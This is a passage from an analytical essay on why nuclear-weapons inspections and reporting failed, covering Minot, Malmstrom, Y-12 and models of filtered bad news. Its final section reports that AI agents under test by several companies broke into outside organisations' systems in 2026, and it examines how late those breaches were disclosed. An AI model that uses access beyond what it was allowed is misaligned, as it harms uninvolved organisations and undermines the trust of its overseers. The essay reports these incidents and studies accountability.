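Air Force nuclear units faced two main inspections, which Major General Polly Peyer described in written answers for the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). Peyer had reviewed the Air Force's nuclear work after the Minot incident. A surety inspection, held at least every 18 months, tested whether a unit followed the rules for storing, guarding, maintaining and moving its weapons. Commanders relied on it to certify the unit for nuclear work. A readiness inspection tested whether the unit could carry out its wartime mission. The Air Force required one only every five years, so an airman could finish a posting without going through one.

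SAC's inspectors used to arrive with less than an hour's warning and test safety and readiness together, according to *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), a report by the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management. After SAC closed in 1992, its successors began publishing their inspection schedules. By 2007 a unit could know the date of a surety inspection 18 months ahead, and it got 72 hours' warning of even a "no-notice" inspection. The inspectors' average experience of nuclear work also fell, from 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 years in 2007.

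With that much notice, a commander could put forward his best people and equipment. Peyer's team found that many units did this, and called it "cherry-picking". When the team asked unit leaders whether inspection results showed what their units could do, they split almost evenly.

The pass rate should have made senior officers suspicious. Between 1988 and 2005, Air Force units passed 333 of 406 surety inspections, or 82 per cent. In the fiscal years 2006 and 2007 they passed all 18. Had each unit still had an 82 per cent chance of passing, a run like that would have been unlikely:

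0.82^18 ≈ 0.03

The task force that collected the figures wrote that "something is clearly wrong" and attributed the anomalies to the inspections, although the units might have improved.

### Six warheads at Minot

In the summer of 2007, Minot was sending retired cruise missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Crews removed the nuclear warheads, mounted the missiles six to a frame called a pylon, and hung one pylon under each wing of a B-52. By late August they had moved more than 200 missiles this way.

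On the morning of 29 August, a crew took two pylons out of a storage bunker, and one of them still had its warheads. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) sets out the checks that should have caught the mistake. Arms Control Wonk's *Minot AFB Investigation, meet FOIA* adds details from the Air Force's investigation, which Major General Douglas Raaberg led.

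| Stage | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Crews follow the current plan | Planners replaced one pylon with another, but crews used slides that listed the old one |
| Bunker | The crew checks the payload of every missile before any other work starts | The crew did not check properly; some testimony suggests that nobody carried the torch needed to see inside |
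| Control centre | Staff look up each pylon in a tracking program | Nobody had trained the person on duty to use it |
| Towing | The towing crew checks the payloads | The crew hitched up the trailer without checking |
| Handover at the aircraft | The crew chief checks the payloads | The crew chief accepted the missiles unchecked |
| Before take-off | The aircrew checks all twelve missiles | One officer looked at the six on the right wing, which were harmless |

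A deputy maintenance chief noticed that the number on the pylon was not the one he expected, but he did not tell his supervisor.

The loaded bomber then stood on the tarmac for 15 hours without the special guard that nuclear weapons require, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How warheads made an unplanned flight*. It landed at Barksdale late the next morning and stood there for nine more hours. That evening a Barksdale transport crew checked the missiles, as the rules required, and found the warheads.

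Suppose each of four crews overlooks a live warhead once in a hundred times (the figures are invented). If their mistakes are independent, all four will overlook it only once in a hundred million times. But the crews at Minot all believed the missiles were empty, so they all had the same reason not to look. Airmen told Raaberg that they were only ferrying "carcasses".

Crews at Minot had also been cutting corners for some time. The check in the bunker was supposed to take about 45 minutes, but they had got used to hitching up the trailer before it was finished. Some airmen did not think that "verify" in their checklist meant they had to look. The base had once marked harmless pylons with large signs and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a sheet of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring crews to sign for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, though it still required this for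 missile warheads.

### What the inspectors had seen

Air Combat Command's *Defense Nuclear Surety Inspection conducted at Minot* (2008) dates the bomber wing's last surety inspection before the incident to June 2006. Johnson's *Team Minot achieves NSIs highest ratings*, an article from the base's public affairs office, evidently describes the same inspection. One inspector told the base, "You Rock". A general with 39 years' service said he had never seen such results. The inspectors named the bomber wing's munitions team among those that had impressed them most, for "logistic movement", the work of moving weapons.

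Raaberg reviewed Minot's inspections back to 1996 and found nothing that pointed to the coming failure, and no sign of cherry-picking. When senators asked whether this discredited the inspections, he said it did not, because a surety inspection measures whether a unit can meet the standards and was never meant to assess the culture of the whole force.

Larry Welch, a retired general who had run both SAC and the Air Force, led the Defense Science Board's investigation and took a harsher view. He told the senators that the inspectors had done what their leaders wanted, but that nobody had made the inspections demanding enough to expose weaknesses. Some readiness inspections required a wing to prepare only one aircraft.

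Raaberg may well be right that the munitions team moved weapons correctly in front of inspectors in 2006. But commanders used the grade as evidence of how the team worked on ordinary days. An announced inspection is poor evidence of that, because a crew that skips a 45-minute check when nobody is watching will still perform it in front of inspectors.

The next inspection, in May 2008, was much tougher. More than 140 inspectors spent nearly ten days with the bomber wing and found deficiencies in security and in logistics movement, which inspectors had praised two years earlier. The wing passed a re-inspection that August, according to Air Combat Command's *Minot successfully completes re-inspection* (2008).

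### What the Air Force told its superiors and the public

The Air Force promptly reported the flight to the Secretary of Defense, Robert Gates, and to President George W. Bush. It told the public nothing until somebody in the service leaked the story to the *Military Times*, which published it on 5 September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear* argues that without the newspaper's reporter the incident would probably have stayed secret. Officials' usual reason for silence was the policy against discussing where nuclear weapons are.

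At the Senate hearing in February 2008, Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell said the weapons had never been unsafe and were "always in the hands of America's airmen". Senator Carl Levin asked whether the pilots had known what they were carrying, and Darnell said they had not. Levin then asked whether the warheads could have scattered plutonium if the crew had dropped them in an emergency. Darnell did not know.

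The Air Force later answered in writing that the chance was very small but not zero. The warheads contained the insensitive explosive that Sandia and Los Alamos had recommended in 1972, which made the mistake much less dangerous. But it gave no protection against theft, and for 36 hours nobody would have known that a warhead was missing.

About 25 people had failed to perform a required duty. The Air Force removed seven leaders, including the wing's commander. Schlosser told Nextgov in 2013 that responsibility for a failure on so many levels lay at the top. In the accidents he had studied, he said, the technician with the wrong tool was usually the one who suffered.

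### The parts sent to Taiwan

When the generals assured the Senate that their control of nuclear weapons was sound, the forward sections of four Minuteman missiles were in Taiwan. The Air Force had shipped them there in October and November 2006 instead of the helicopter batteries Taiwan had ordered (The Washington Times, 2009). The sections contained fuzes, which help to set off a warhead, but no nuclear material. American officials did not realise the mistake until March 2008.

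After Minot, the Air Force had counted its nuclear weapons and found them all. The fuzes were not weapons, so even a perfect count could not show that they were missing.

In June 2008 Gates dismissed the Air Force's civilian head and its top general. He also appointed a task force under James Schlesinger, who as Secretary of Defense had dealt with the bombs in Greece and Turkey in 1974. That September the task force reported an "unambiguous, dramatic, and unacceptable decline" in the Air Force's commitment to nuclear work.

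Staffing reports also made units look better than they were. When a nuclear unit sent an airman to a war zone, its reports still showed his post as filled. One commander said that his bomber wing's maintenance was "not mission capable" and that he could not get help. Promotion prospects gave officers a reason to leave nuclear work. Between 2000 and 2007, bomber navigators with nuclear experience won promotion at rates 1 to 14 per cent below those of other navigators, and a tour overseas looked good on an officer's record.

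The task force also had trouble getting bad news from the people it interviewed. Its members learned from the press that airmen had recently mishandled code components for missiles. No Air Force leader had told them, even in private. The members called this silence a symptom of weak leadership. They did not report that anyone had ordered it, but several generals knew the task force's purpose and had ample opportunity to mention the incident.

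The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* objects that the task force went beyond fixing problems and campaigned for nuclear weapons. Gates had partly invited this by asking the members to strengthen confidence in the American deterrent as well as in safe handling. The criticism applies to the task force's claims about the value of bombers, but not to the inspection figures or the missing parts.

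### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

The next scandal was over written tests at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Launch officers there took monthly tests on their equipment, the launch codes and the handling of war orders, and the pass mark was 90 per cent. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that investigators looking into drug use had found officers sending each other answers by text message. It first suspected 34 officers, then 92, about half of the base's launch crews. The final count was about a hundred, and investigators cleared nine of them.

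Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, visited the missile bases and concluded that most of these officers had not needed to cheat to pass. They cheated to get 100 per cent, because commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote.

A perfect record was a much harder demand than the pass mark suggests. Take an officer who has a 98 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, and give him a test of 30 questions every month. (These figures are invented.) He has about a 97 per cent chance of scoring at least 90 per cent on all twelve tests in a year. His chance of twelve perfect scores is the chance of getting 360 questions right in a row:

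0.98^360 ≈ 0.0007

That is about one in 1,400. If most of a squadron has perfect records, either the questions are very easy or people are sharing answers. A commander then learns almost nothing from the scores about which officers need more training.

In March 2014 the Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom, and the head of the wing resigned. Former launch officers told reporters that crews had shared test answers for decades, so the pressure for perfect scores probably predated those commanders.

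Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the whole nuclear force. Madelyn Creedon, a senior official who had been the Senate committee's counsel at the 2008 hearing, led the internal one with Rear Admiral Peter Fanta. Welch led the independent one with John Harvey, a retired admiral. Both teams described officers who feared that a small mistake would end their careers. Commanders had the same fear, so they supervised minor tasks themselves and left junior officers little to decide. Crews spent much of their time preparing for inspections. They had also stopped believing leaders who called the nuclear mission the first priority, because they could see how old their equipment was. Crews at the three missile bases had been sharing one set of tools for attaching warheads, which they sent between bases by courier.

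The Air Force did not tell the reviewers about at least one accident. Robert Burns of the Associated Press reported in January 2016 that on 17 May 2014, during both reviews, three airmen had damaged a Minuteman missile in a Colorado silo while troubleshooting it. The Air Force confirmed the accident and put the damage at $1.8 million, but kept the investigation report secret.

The independent team finished its report about two weeks after the accident, so the Air Force may not yet have known the cause. But it knew that a missile was damaged and that it had taken the three airmen off nuclear work, which were problems of the kind the reviewers were studying. No released document shows that anyone decided to keep the accident from them. As in 2008, an outside team examined how well the Air Force looked after its missiles without hearing about a recent failure.

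### Guards who knew the test

Tests on the civilian side of the weapons programme had the same problem. Y-12, a plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium. In June 2003 its guards, who worked for a contractor, fought off four mock attacks, although computer simulations had predicted that they would lose at least two. The Energy Department's manager at the site thought the result was too good and asked for an inquiry.

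The department's inspector general reported in January 2004 that two guards had seen the simulations before the test. Current and former guards also told his staff that such cheating went back to the mid-1980s. They said colleagues had learned in advance which building the attackers would target and whether there would be a diversion, and that some had disabled the laser sensors that recorded when a guard was "shot". The accounts of earlier cheating depend on the guards' memories, but the evidence about the 2003 test was enough to invalidate its result.

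A real intrusion occurred at Y-12 on 28 July 2012, when three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the building that holds the uranium. They painted slogans on it and hammered at the wall before a guard confronted them. Cameras that should have shown them had been broken for months, and guards were used to false alarms. The break-in showed that the plant's basic security equipment did not work, but because the intruders were unarmed amateurs, it did not show whether Y-12 could have stopped a trained team.

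The department sent inspectors, who planned to give the guards a written test. Before the test, an inspector found a copy in a patrol car, with the answers. Officials had sent it to the contractor's managers to check for accuracy, and it had passed from them to the guards.

### Stricter inspections and lower stakes

After Minot, the Air Force made its inspections stricter. Units failed three of the first sixteen surety inspections in fiscal year 2008, after two years without a failure. Inspectors were finding faults they had missed before, and the units had probably not become worse, so the lower pass rate was a sign that the inspections had improved. In 2009, the Air Force put its nuclear bombers and missiles under a new command, Global Strike Command.

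The number of inspections then became a problem too. In 2011 the Defense Science Board reviewed the Air Force's progress. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that the board found real improvement but also serious remaining problems, and recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units. Three years later, Hagel's reviewers still heard that crews worked to satisfy the inspectors. The Associated Press' *Nuclear Woes Began at Minot* describes a "recurring cycle of trouble and recovery" at the nuclear bases.

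Surprise inspections show how a crew works on an ordinary day, but the crew still has reason to hide its errors if one error can end a career. After Malmstrom, the Air Force lowered the stakes of the monthly tests by marking them only as pass or fail, so commanders could no longer rank officers by score. An officer who knows enough to pass now gains nothing by cheating to get a perfect score, though one who expects to fail still has a reason to cheat.

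The Air Force has since returned to no-notice inspections. Defense News reported in early 2026 that Air Force leaders were using them to get more aircraft ready for war at any moment. The effort covers far more than the nuclear force, and it is too recent to know whether units will admit more faults or only prepare for inspections all year round.

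## Why bad news did not travel upward

When Senator Glenn visited Sandia in April 1989, the new Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, apparently knew nothing of the laboratory's worries about the SRAM-A missile. More than fourteen years had passed since the Fowler Letter, and thousands of people had seen the burned-board briefing. One explanation for such failures is that information gets lost in a long chain of command. Another is that people sensibly stay quiet because speaking up would hurt their careers. A kinder explanation is that the people who held the weapons believed the weapons were safe.

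### Losses along the chain

*A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) assumes that officials act in their own interest at least part of the time. Their superiors decide whether to promote them, so they slant the information they send up. Downs thought that these distortions often accumulate from one level to the next instead of cancelling out, leaving the people at the top with a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Gordon Tullock compared the process to whispering a message down a line of people. He argued that errors grow exponentially with the number of people in the line (quoted in Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*).

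Suppose that each of n levels passes on a share r of the bad news it receives. The share that reaches the top is r^n:

0.5^6 ≈ 0.016

0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

If six levels each pass on half of the bad news they receive, only 1.6 per cent reaches the top. Even if seven levels each pass on nine-tenths, less than half reaches the top. These pass-on rates are invented, but they show how bad news can be lost without anyone lying. A commander who receives ten reports and forwards the five that look serious may think he is saving his superior's time.

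The person at the top cannot correct for the loss because he does not know r. One report that reaches him might represent two problems at the bottom or sixty-four.

Downs recommended duplicate channels and routes that bypass the middle levels. These let leaders check what the official channel leaves out, though they look wasteful. In this model, a bypass helps much more than a duplicate. Adding a second, independent chain of six levels raises a given report's chance of reaching the top from 1.6 to 3.1 per cent, while a route that skips four of the six levels raises it to 25 per cent. Glenn's visit and the JCAE's 1960 tour of European bases were both bypasses.

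Downs also thought the heads of large organisations fear thorough investigations by outsiders, because they know some of what happens below them does not serve the organisation's stated goals. This fear may help explain why General Norstad's headquarters kept out a State Department officer in 1960 and worried that the JCAE's staff would want to come next.

Filtering explains the accident records well. The Pentagon considered hundreds of incidents too minor to report to Sandia's safety officials. Each omission may have seemed reasonable, but together they deprived designers of useful evidence. Filtering explains the SRAM-A case less well. Only a few levels separated Bob Peurifoy from Watkins, and officials at most of them had heard the warning. It stopped with particular people rather than weakening gradually. They referred it to somebody else or did not answer.

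News of NORAD's false alarms in June 1980, by contrast, reached President Carter within days. Staff at several command posts had seen the false missile warnings at the same time, and bomber crews had started their engines, so no single officer could have kept the alarms secret.

The share that gets through probably also depends on the kind of information. A study of 215 departments, *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy*, found that control over outputs passed through three levels with little loss, while control over behaviour showed almost no consistency between levels. The study was about supervision, not bad news, but it suggests that treating r as constant is too simple. For example, a headquarters can know exactly how many bombers are on alert but have little idea whether crews look inside a missile before they tow it.

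### When silence pays

A person who knows of a weakness also has to decide whether to report it. Suppose that reporting will certainly cost him R, in extra work, a failed inspection or an angry commander. If he keeps quiet, he pays a larger cost, D, but only if somebody discovers what he did. If the probability of discovery is q, his expected cost from silence is qD. Silence therefore pays when

R > qD

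Suppose the burden of reporting a problem is R = 1 for a subordinate, the penalty if he is caught hiding it is D = 5, and the chance of discovery is q = 0.1. His expected penalty for silence is qD = 0.5, half the burden of reporting, so he keeps quiet. If his commander makes reporting easier and R falls to 0.3, he does better to report, even though the penalty and the chance of discovery have not changed.

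The commander could instead raise the penalty for concealment above 10. But commanders often punish the fault as well as the concealment, and someone who expects to lose his career over a fault will count that loss as part of R. In 2014, officers told Secretary Hagel's reviewers that one small mistake could end a career, which would make R high.

Rare accidents also keep q small. A bad safety switch may look normal until a fire reaches it. Suppose that serious fires happen once in ten years, that one fire in a hundred would expose the fault, and that an officer keeps his post for three years. The chance that the fault comes to light during his posting is about

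3 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.003

Even with R at 0.3, the penalty would have to exceed 100, twenty times the original D, before reporting became the better choice. (All these figures are invented.) If the fault is discovered later, investigators still have to prove that he knew about it. Inspectors can raise q without waiting for a fire, but not if the unit knows when they are coming and what they will look at.

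A written warning makes its recipient easier to blame for an accident, because it proves that he knew of the danger. This may be why the Fowler Letter caused such anger in Washington. But most of its recipients did not act. They could expect to leave office before an accident happened, while a retrofit would cost money and a limit on alerts would reduce readiness straight away.

The model explains why most people stayed quiet better than it explains why a few spoke up. Peurifoy pressed his case from 1973 until the end of the 1980s, against the wishes of several superiors, and gained little that R or D would measure. Downs called such officials "zealots", people who are loyal to a fairly narrow policy and seek influence to carry it out.

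### Rewards for what can be counted

Safety also competes with other duties for a person's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed an employer, the "principal", who gives a worker, the "agent", several tasks and can measure some of them better than others. With two tasks, the agent's pay might be

w = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b

Here x₁ and x₂ are the measured results, a₁ and a₂ are the rewards for each unit, and b is fixed pay. The agent's effort costs him the same whichever task he spends it on, so a higher reward for one task draws his attention away from the other. If the employer cannot measure the second task at all, a₂ has to be zero, and a higher a₁ makes the neglect worse. The best contract may then be a fixed wage with no bonus for either task. (This assumes that the agent will do a fair amount of work without one.)

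Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example was paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would then teach what was on the test and neglect curiosity and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her geography students answers to a statewide test because she wanted to improve her own rating. The launch officers who shared test answers at Malmstrom had a similar reason.

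SAC could count its ready bombers but not the accidents that careful crews had prevented, so even a commander who cared about safety had good reason to put most of his effort into readiness.

The economists' other remedy is to put tasks that are easy to measure in one job, with strong rewards, and tasks that are hard to measure in another, with steady pay. The US government did the opposite in 1956, when it made the commanders of bases and ships the AEC's custodians as well, although only their readiness was visible every day.

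Minot fits this theory, even though by 2007 the Air Force inspected the safe handling of weapons much more often than readiness for war. The inspectors measured how crews behaved in front of them. Units worked hard at that, but nobody measured their conduct on ordinary days.

### Paying for a warning

Stockfisch, of the RAND Corporation, argued in a report for the Pentagon's research agency that defence information would not improve until managers recognised how incentives affect its quality. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) worked out what kind of incentive would produce early warnings.

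In their model, an agent chooses how hard to work on a project and then learns privately how likely it is to succeed. He reports this to the principal, who can cancel the project or let it run. The best contract pays him most if the project succeeds, least if it fails after he predicted success, and an amount in between if the principal cancels it because of his warning.

The middle payment, the bonus for a warning, should equal the bonus for success multiplied by z, the chance of success below which the principal cancels the project. If z is 0.3 and success pays a bonus of 100, a warning pays 30. An agent who thinks the project has a 20 per cent chance of success expects 20 from staying silent and 30 from speaking up, so he warns her. If he thinks the chance is 50 per cent, he expects 50 from staying silent, so he lets the project run.

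Warnings cost the principal nothing extra if she lets the project finish, for instance if she responds only by licensing another technology as a precaution. She can still judge the agent's work by the result. If she cancels the project, nobody will know whether it would have succeeded, so a lazy agent can use a warning to conceal his lack of effort. To keep him working hard, she has to offer a larger bonus for success. Levitt and Snyder conclude that she should promise in advance to let some projects continue even though she expects them to lose money.

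That advice would be dangerous for nuclear weapons, where a failure could kill thousands of people. Without such a promise, the principal cancels whenever she expects a loss. If G is the gain from success and B the loss from failure, the cutoff becomes

z = B / (B + G)

When the gain and the loss are equal, z is 0.5. When the loss is 99 times the gain, z is 0.99, so the bonus for a warning has to be 99 per cent of the bonus for success. Levitt and Snyder do not apply their formula to catastrophes, but it implies that where failure would be catastrophic, someone whose warning stops the work should get almost as large a bonus as someone who completes it safely. They also find that a principal who cannot commit herself in advance may prefer to go without warnings, because paying for them while also rewarding hard work can cost too much.

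They admit that their model is stylised and that they have only anecdotes to compare it with. One of these is close to the military case. In many police departments, officers deal only with their direct superiors, who punish mistakes severely, so the officers learn to protect themselves from blame. This "almost guarantees that bad news will not travel upward". They add that a police chief may lose little by not knowing. The harm could be far greater when a President relies on false assurances about nuclear weapons.

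Levitt and Snyder also explain why independent auditors are useful. An auditor who had no part in creating a problem has no reason to hide it, but he gains a reason once he discovers that he missed something himself. Sandia was in that position in 1974, when two of its managers feared that asking for a retrofit would make its earlier work look faulty.

Personal danger can motivate people to report faults, as a bonus would. An airline pilot will report a faulty aircraft because he has to fly in it, and an airline that doubted its mechanics could send them along on the flight. SAC's bomber crews also flew with their weapons, but few of them knew what Sandia had learned about charred circuit boards, so the danger gave most of them no reason to complain.

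*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* describes laboratory experiments in which participants disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The experiments tested the theory that people should disclose bad news even without a reward, because if superiors assumed that silence meant the worst, anyone with slightly better news would speak up to avoid suspicion. How much participants withheld depended on what they expected the receivers to do, and on average their expectations were right. A commander who treats an empty accident log as good news encourages his subordinates not to report accidents.

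### Reports that their readers did not believe

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes a US Army in which superiors often know the truth, whereas these models assume they do not. Wong and Gerras, both retired from the Army and working at its War College, held discussions with "scores" of officers and some civilians, including captains, majors, Pentagon staff officers, and former battalion and brigade commanders.

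The Army demanded more than its units could do. A War College study in 2002 found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of compulsory training into 256 available days. A commander who used every day could complete about 86 per cent of the training, but his superiors would rarely accept a report of 86 per cent.

Officers usually denied at first that they had ever sent a false report. After about twenty minutes they started to mention "fudging" or "checking the box". One captain said that a squad of nine would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times, so that every soldier had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90 per cent of his vehicles were ready, although he expected them to break down if anyone ordered them to move.

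Staff officers at the Pentagon said they did not trust the figures they received, and one admitted that he used to send up inaccurate ones himself. Wong and Gerras call this "mutually agreed deception". The superior has a fair idea of the truth, but because nobody has put it in writing, he does not have to act on it. They also think that officers who sign enough inaccurate reports stop seeing signing as a moral choice.

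Some nuclear cases look similar. Bruce Blair claimed that Minuteman crews slept on duty and that the Air Force knew and ignored it. Before 2008, nuclear units reported airmen as filling their posts even when the Air Force had sent them to a war zone.

Wong and Gerras give no sample size and do not report how many officers admitted to each kind of false reporting, so their study cannot show how common it was. They also studied the Army, while the nuclear weapons of the time belonged to the Air Force and the Navy, so their findings may not apply to nuclear units. They pressed officers for specifics when the first answers were evasive, which may have led some to agree too readily. But the officers had little to gain by admitting that they had lied. Another War College study, from 1970, described inaccurate reporting as "rampant", and officers at every rank it sampled, from first lieutenant to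 brigadier general, shared that view.

The two men recommend that senior leaders cut the number of requirements, check minor matters by sampling instead of asking for a signature, and accept a report of 85 per cent compliance when that is the true figure. All three changes would make it easier to report honestly.

### Whether good organisations can prevent accidents

High-reliability theorists believe that an organisation can prevent serious accidents if it is well designed and well run. Purcell (2004), in *The Limits of Safety*, explains that they point to American aircraft carriers, whose crews do dangerous work with few disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed the rival normal accident theory, which holds that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in technologies that are both complex and "tightly coupled". Complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and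 tight coupling makes failures spread before anyone can stop them.

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, based partly on formerly classified archives, tests the two theories on nuclear weapons. Its cases are the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD's warning system and the B-52 crash near Thule. It also uses later events, such as the nuclear alert of 1973, to see whether the military had learned from earlier mistakes.

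| Subject | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Backups can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | Backups add complexity, can fail together and encourage carelessness |
| Discipline | Training and a shared culture let people on the spot act safely | Strong loyalty leads people to hide the organisation's mistakes |
| Learning | Organisations improve through experience, near misses and exercises | Blame, secrecy and self-interest distort the record |

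The value of redundancy depends on whether the backups can fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks each miss one fault in a hundred. If they fail independently, both miss one fault in 10,000. But if a shared cause also disables both checks one time in a thousand, about one fault in 900 gets through. Adding a third check that the same cause can disable reduces this only to about one in a thousand. (These figures are also invented.) In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety* (1995), Sagan called such shared causes "hidden common-mode failures".

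*On the Brink*, The American Scholar's review of Schlosser's *Command and Control*, gives another reason for doubt. Extra precautions can make operators too confident, as at Minot, where everyone assumed somebody else would check the missiles.

SAC had sent the B-52 to Thule as a backup to watch over the early-warning radar, which put four hydrogen bombs in the air above the radar. If one had detonated there, it could have destroyed both the aircraft and the radar and looked like the surprise attack that SAC feared.

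NORAD's false alarms are better evidence that redundancy works than that it fails. Officers rejected the computer's warnings within minutes because neither the satellites nor the radars confirmed them. In these cases, redundancy worked when the second check was independent of whatever had caused the first to fail.

The evidence on discipline is less clear. During the 1980 Damascus accident, the local commander wanted to open the silo to let the fuel vapour escape. According to The American Scholar, SAC's headquarters overruled him because it feared that an explosion would throw the warhead out of the open silo. The missile later exploded with the silo closed, and the warhead was thrown out anyway. High-reliability theorists would give the people on the spot more authority, so the outcome does not count against their theory, but nobody can know whether venting would have worked.

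The Air Force then blamed David Livingston, the airman who had died. He had switched on a fan, and its spark ignited the vapour. The Air Force said nobody had ordered him to switch it on. Jeff Kennedy, who had gone into the complex with him, strongly disputed this. An airman who followed the dispute would have learned that being connected with an accident was risky, which would have made him less likely to report a problem.

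Sagan argued that organisations learn too little because their members protect their own interests. In the review he also credited Damascus and other accidents with improvements such as solid-fuel missiles, less sensitive explosive, and strong and weak links. The Damascus accident, in 1980, cannot have produced them, because solid-fuel Minutemen had been on alert since 1962 and Sandia had begun developing the links in 1969. Earlier accidents may have contributed more. After Thule, SAC stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, but that was seven years after Goldsboro and two after Palomares.

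Sagan's case is strongest on learning, because the secrecy and delay are well documented. His opponents can answer that the Air Force often ignored their advice. At Minot it announced its inspections in advance and put an untrained person in the control centre, and a better-run unit might have caught the mistake. That reply is fair, but they could defend their theory this way after any accident, by treating the accident itself as proof that the organisation was badly run. Perrow's supporters can defend theirs in a similar way, by saying that a safe organisation has not had its accident yet.

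### What the missing explosion shows

No American nuclear weapon is known to have produced an accidental nuclear explosion. The optimists have no better evidence, and it does rule out some high estimates of the risk. Suppose the risk had been the same in each of about eighty years. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of getting through all eighty without an explosion would have been less than 2 per cent:

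0.95^80 ≈ 0.017

If the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of eighty years without one would have been about 45 per cent. At a risk of one in 10,000 a year, it would have been about 99 per cent. The clean record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. Somebody who started out thinking the two estimates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of nearly one in three. At that higher risk, an accidental explosion at some point in the eighty years was more likely than not.

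The record also cannot be used to decide between the two theories, because both sides expect serious accidents to be rare. Near-accidents are more useful, especially if investigators can establish how many independent safeguards were left. In the first bomb at Goldsboro, only one switch was left to prevent an explosion. During the false alarms of 1980, officers still had to check the sensors, hold two more conferences and persuade the President before anyone could launch a missile. The bomb came much closer to exploding than the country came to war, although people describe both as close calls.

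Even the list of near-accidents depends on what people reported. Sagan searched the archives and found several that no outsider had known about, and nobody knows how many others left no record.

### Two groups with different beliefs

Wellerstein draws a much less accusing explanation from Schlosser's book. The engineers who studied the weapons' safety and the officers who held the weapons belonged to separate organisations, and each group believed what it said. Air Force leaders thought the weapons were safe and dismissed the warnings as civilian nonsense.

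Partial knowledge could make an officer more confident that the weapons were safe. Someone who had handled them and knew they were one-point safe might not have known about the separate danger from the firing system. This also explains why people with the same clearances honestly disagreed about how dangerous an accident had been.

If an officer sees no weakness, he has nothing to conceal, and R and D do not matter. Making it easier to report will not help, but showing him evidence may. Watkins reportedly became alarmed as soon as he heard about the SRAM-A. General Leaf, the Air Force's inspector general, looked into the matter again after the Grand Forks fire, and better firefighting at SAC's bases followed. Even Harold Smith, who rejected Sandia's finding, gave technical reasons. The airmen at Minot also fit this explanation, since they towed live warheads that they thought were "carcasses".

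Distance from the technical work cannot explain every case. Don Cotter, Tom Cook and Al Narath had all spent years near the engineers. Cotter, a former Sandia manager, told the laboratory from his post at the Pentagon that the stockpile was safe. Cook and Narath opposed the retrofits while they were still at Sandia. All three men's responsibility for budgets and for the laboratory's reputation may explain their views better. General Lemnitzer understood the coded locks he sincerely opposed, and he made a reasonable point about wartime communications.

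In some cases people clearly knew about the problem. SAC's historians recorded that the Minuteman launch centres had held the enable code, so ignorance cannot explain why the code was set to eight zeros. The launch officers who cheated at Malmstrom knew what they were doing, as did the Pentagon officials who delayed the annual report to President Bush because of what it said about the SRAM-A.

The handling of accident records involved both deliberate withholding and honest ignorance. Wellerstein acknowledges that officers and engineers sometimes communicated badly on purpose. An officer could sincerely tell his superiors that his weapons were safe because someone else had kept the accident reports from the engineers who might have told him otherwise.

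## How AI companies have disclosed their own failures

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were testing got into other organisations' computers. An agent carries out a task by taking its own steps on a computer, such as running programs or searching websites. The developer usually knew the most about what its agent had done, much as SAC did after an accident with a bomb. It also had a large say in who heard about it and when.

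A company may announce a break-in late because it discovered the break-in late, knew about it but was slow to notify the victim, or concealed it. Dates can distinguish late discovery from slow notification, but they cannot prove concealment.

### The dates

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
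| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs from late May | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August |
| Google, three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent gained access, so accounts that use the American date for the access and the Australian date for the notice give 84 days instead of 83.

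Anthropic disclosed its cases nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that they occurred in misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta made a similar admission in the weeks after the attack. Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report. Google reportedly confirmed this in September, after a press report.

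At least three months therefore passed before the public learned of Google's test or the earliest of Anthropic's. Anthropic may have discovered its failures late, after the Hugging Face news led it to search its old tests, or it may have known already and waited. Google's delay looks worse if the company disclosed the test only after a journalist asked, but the dates would be the same if it was still investigating.

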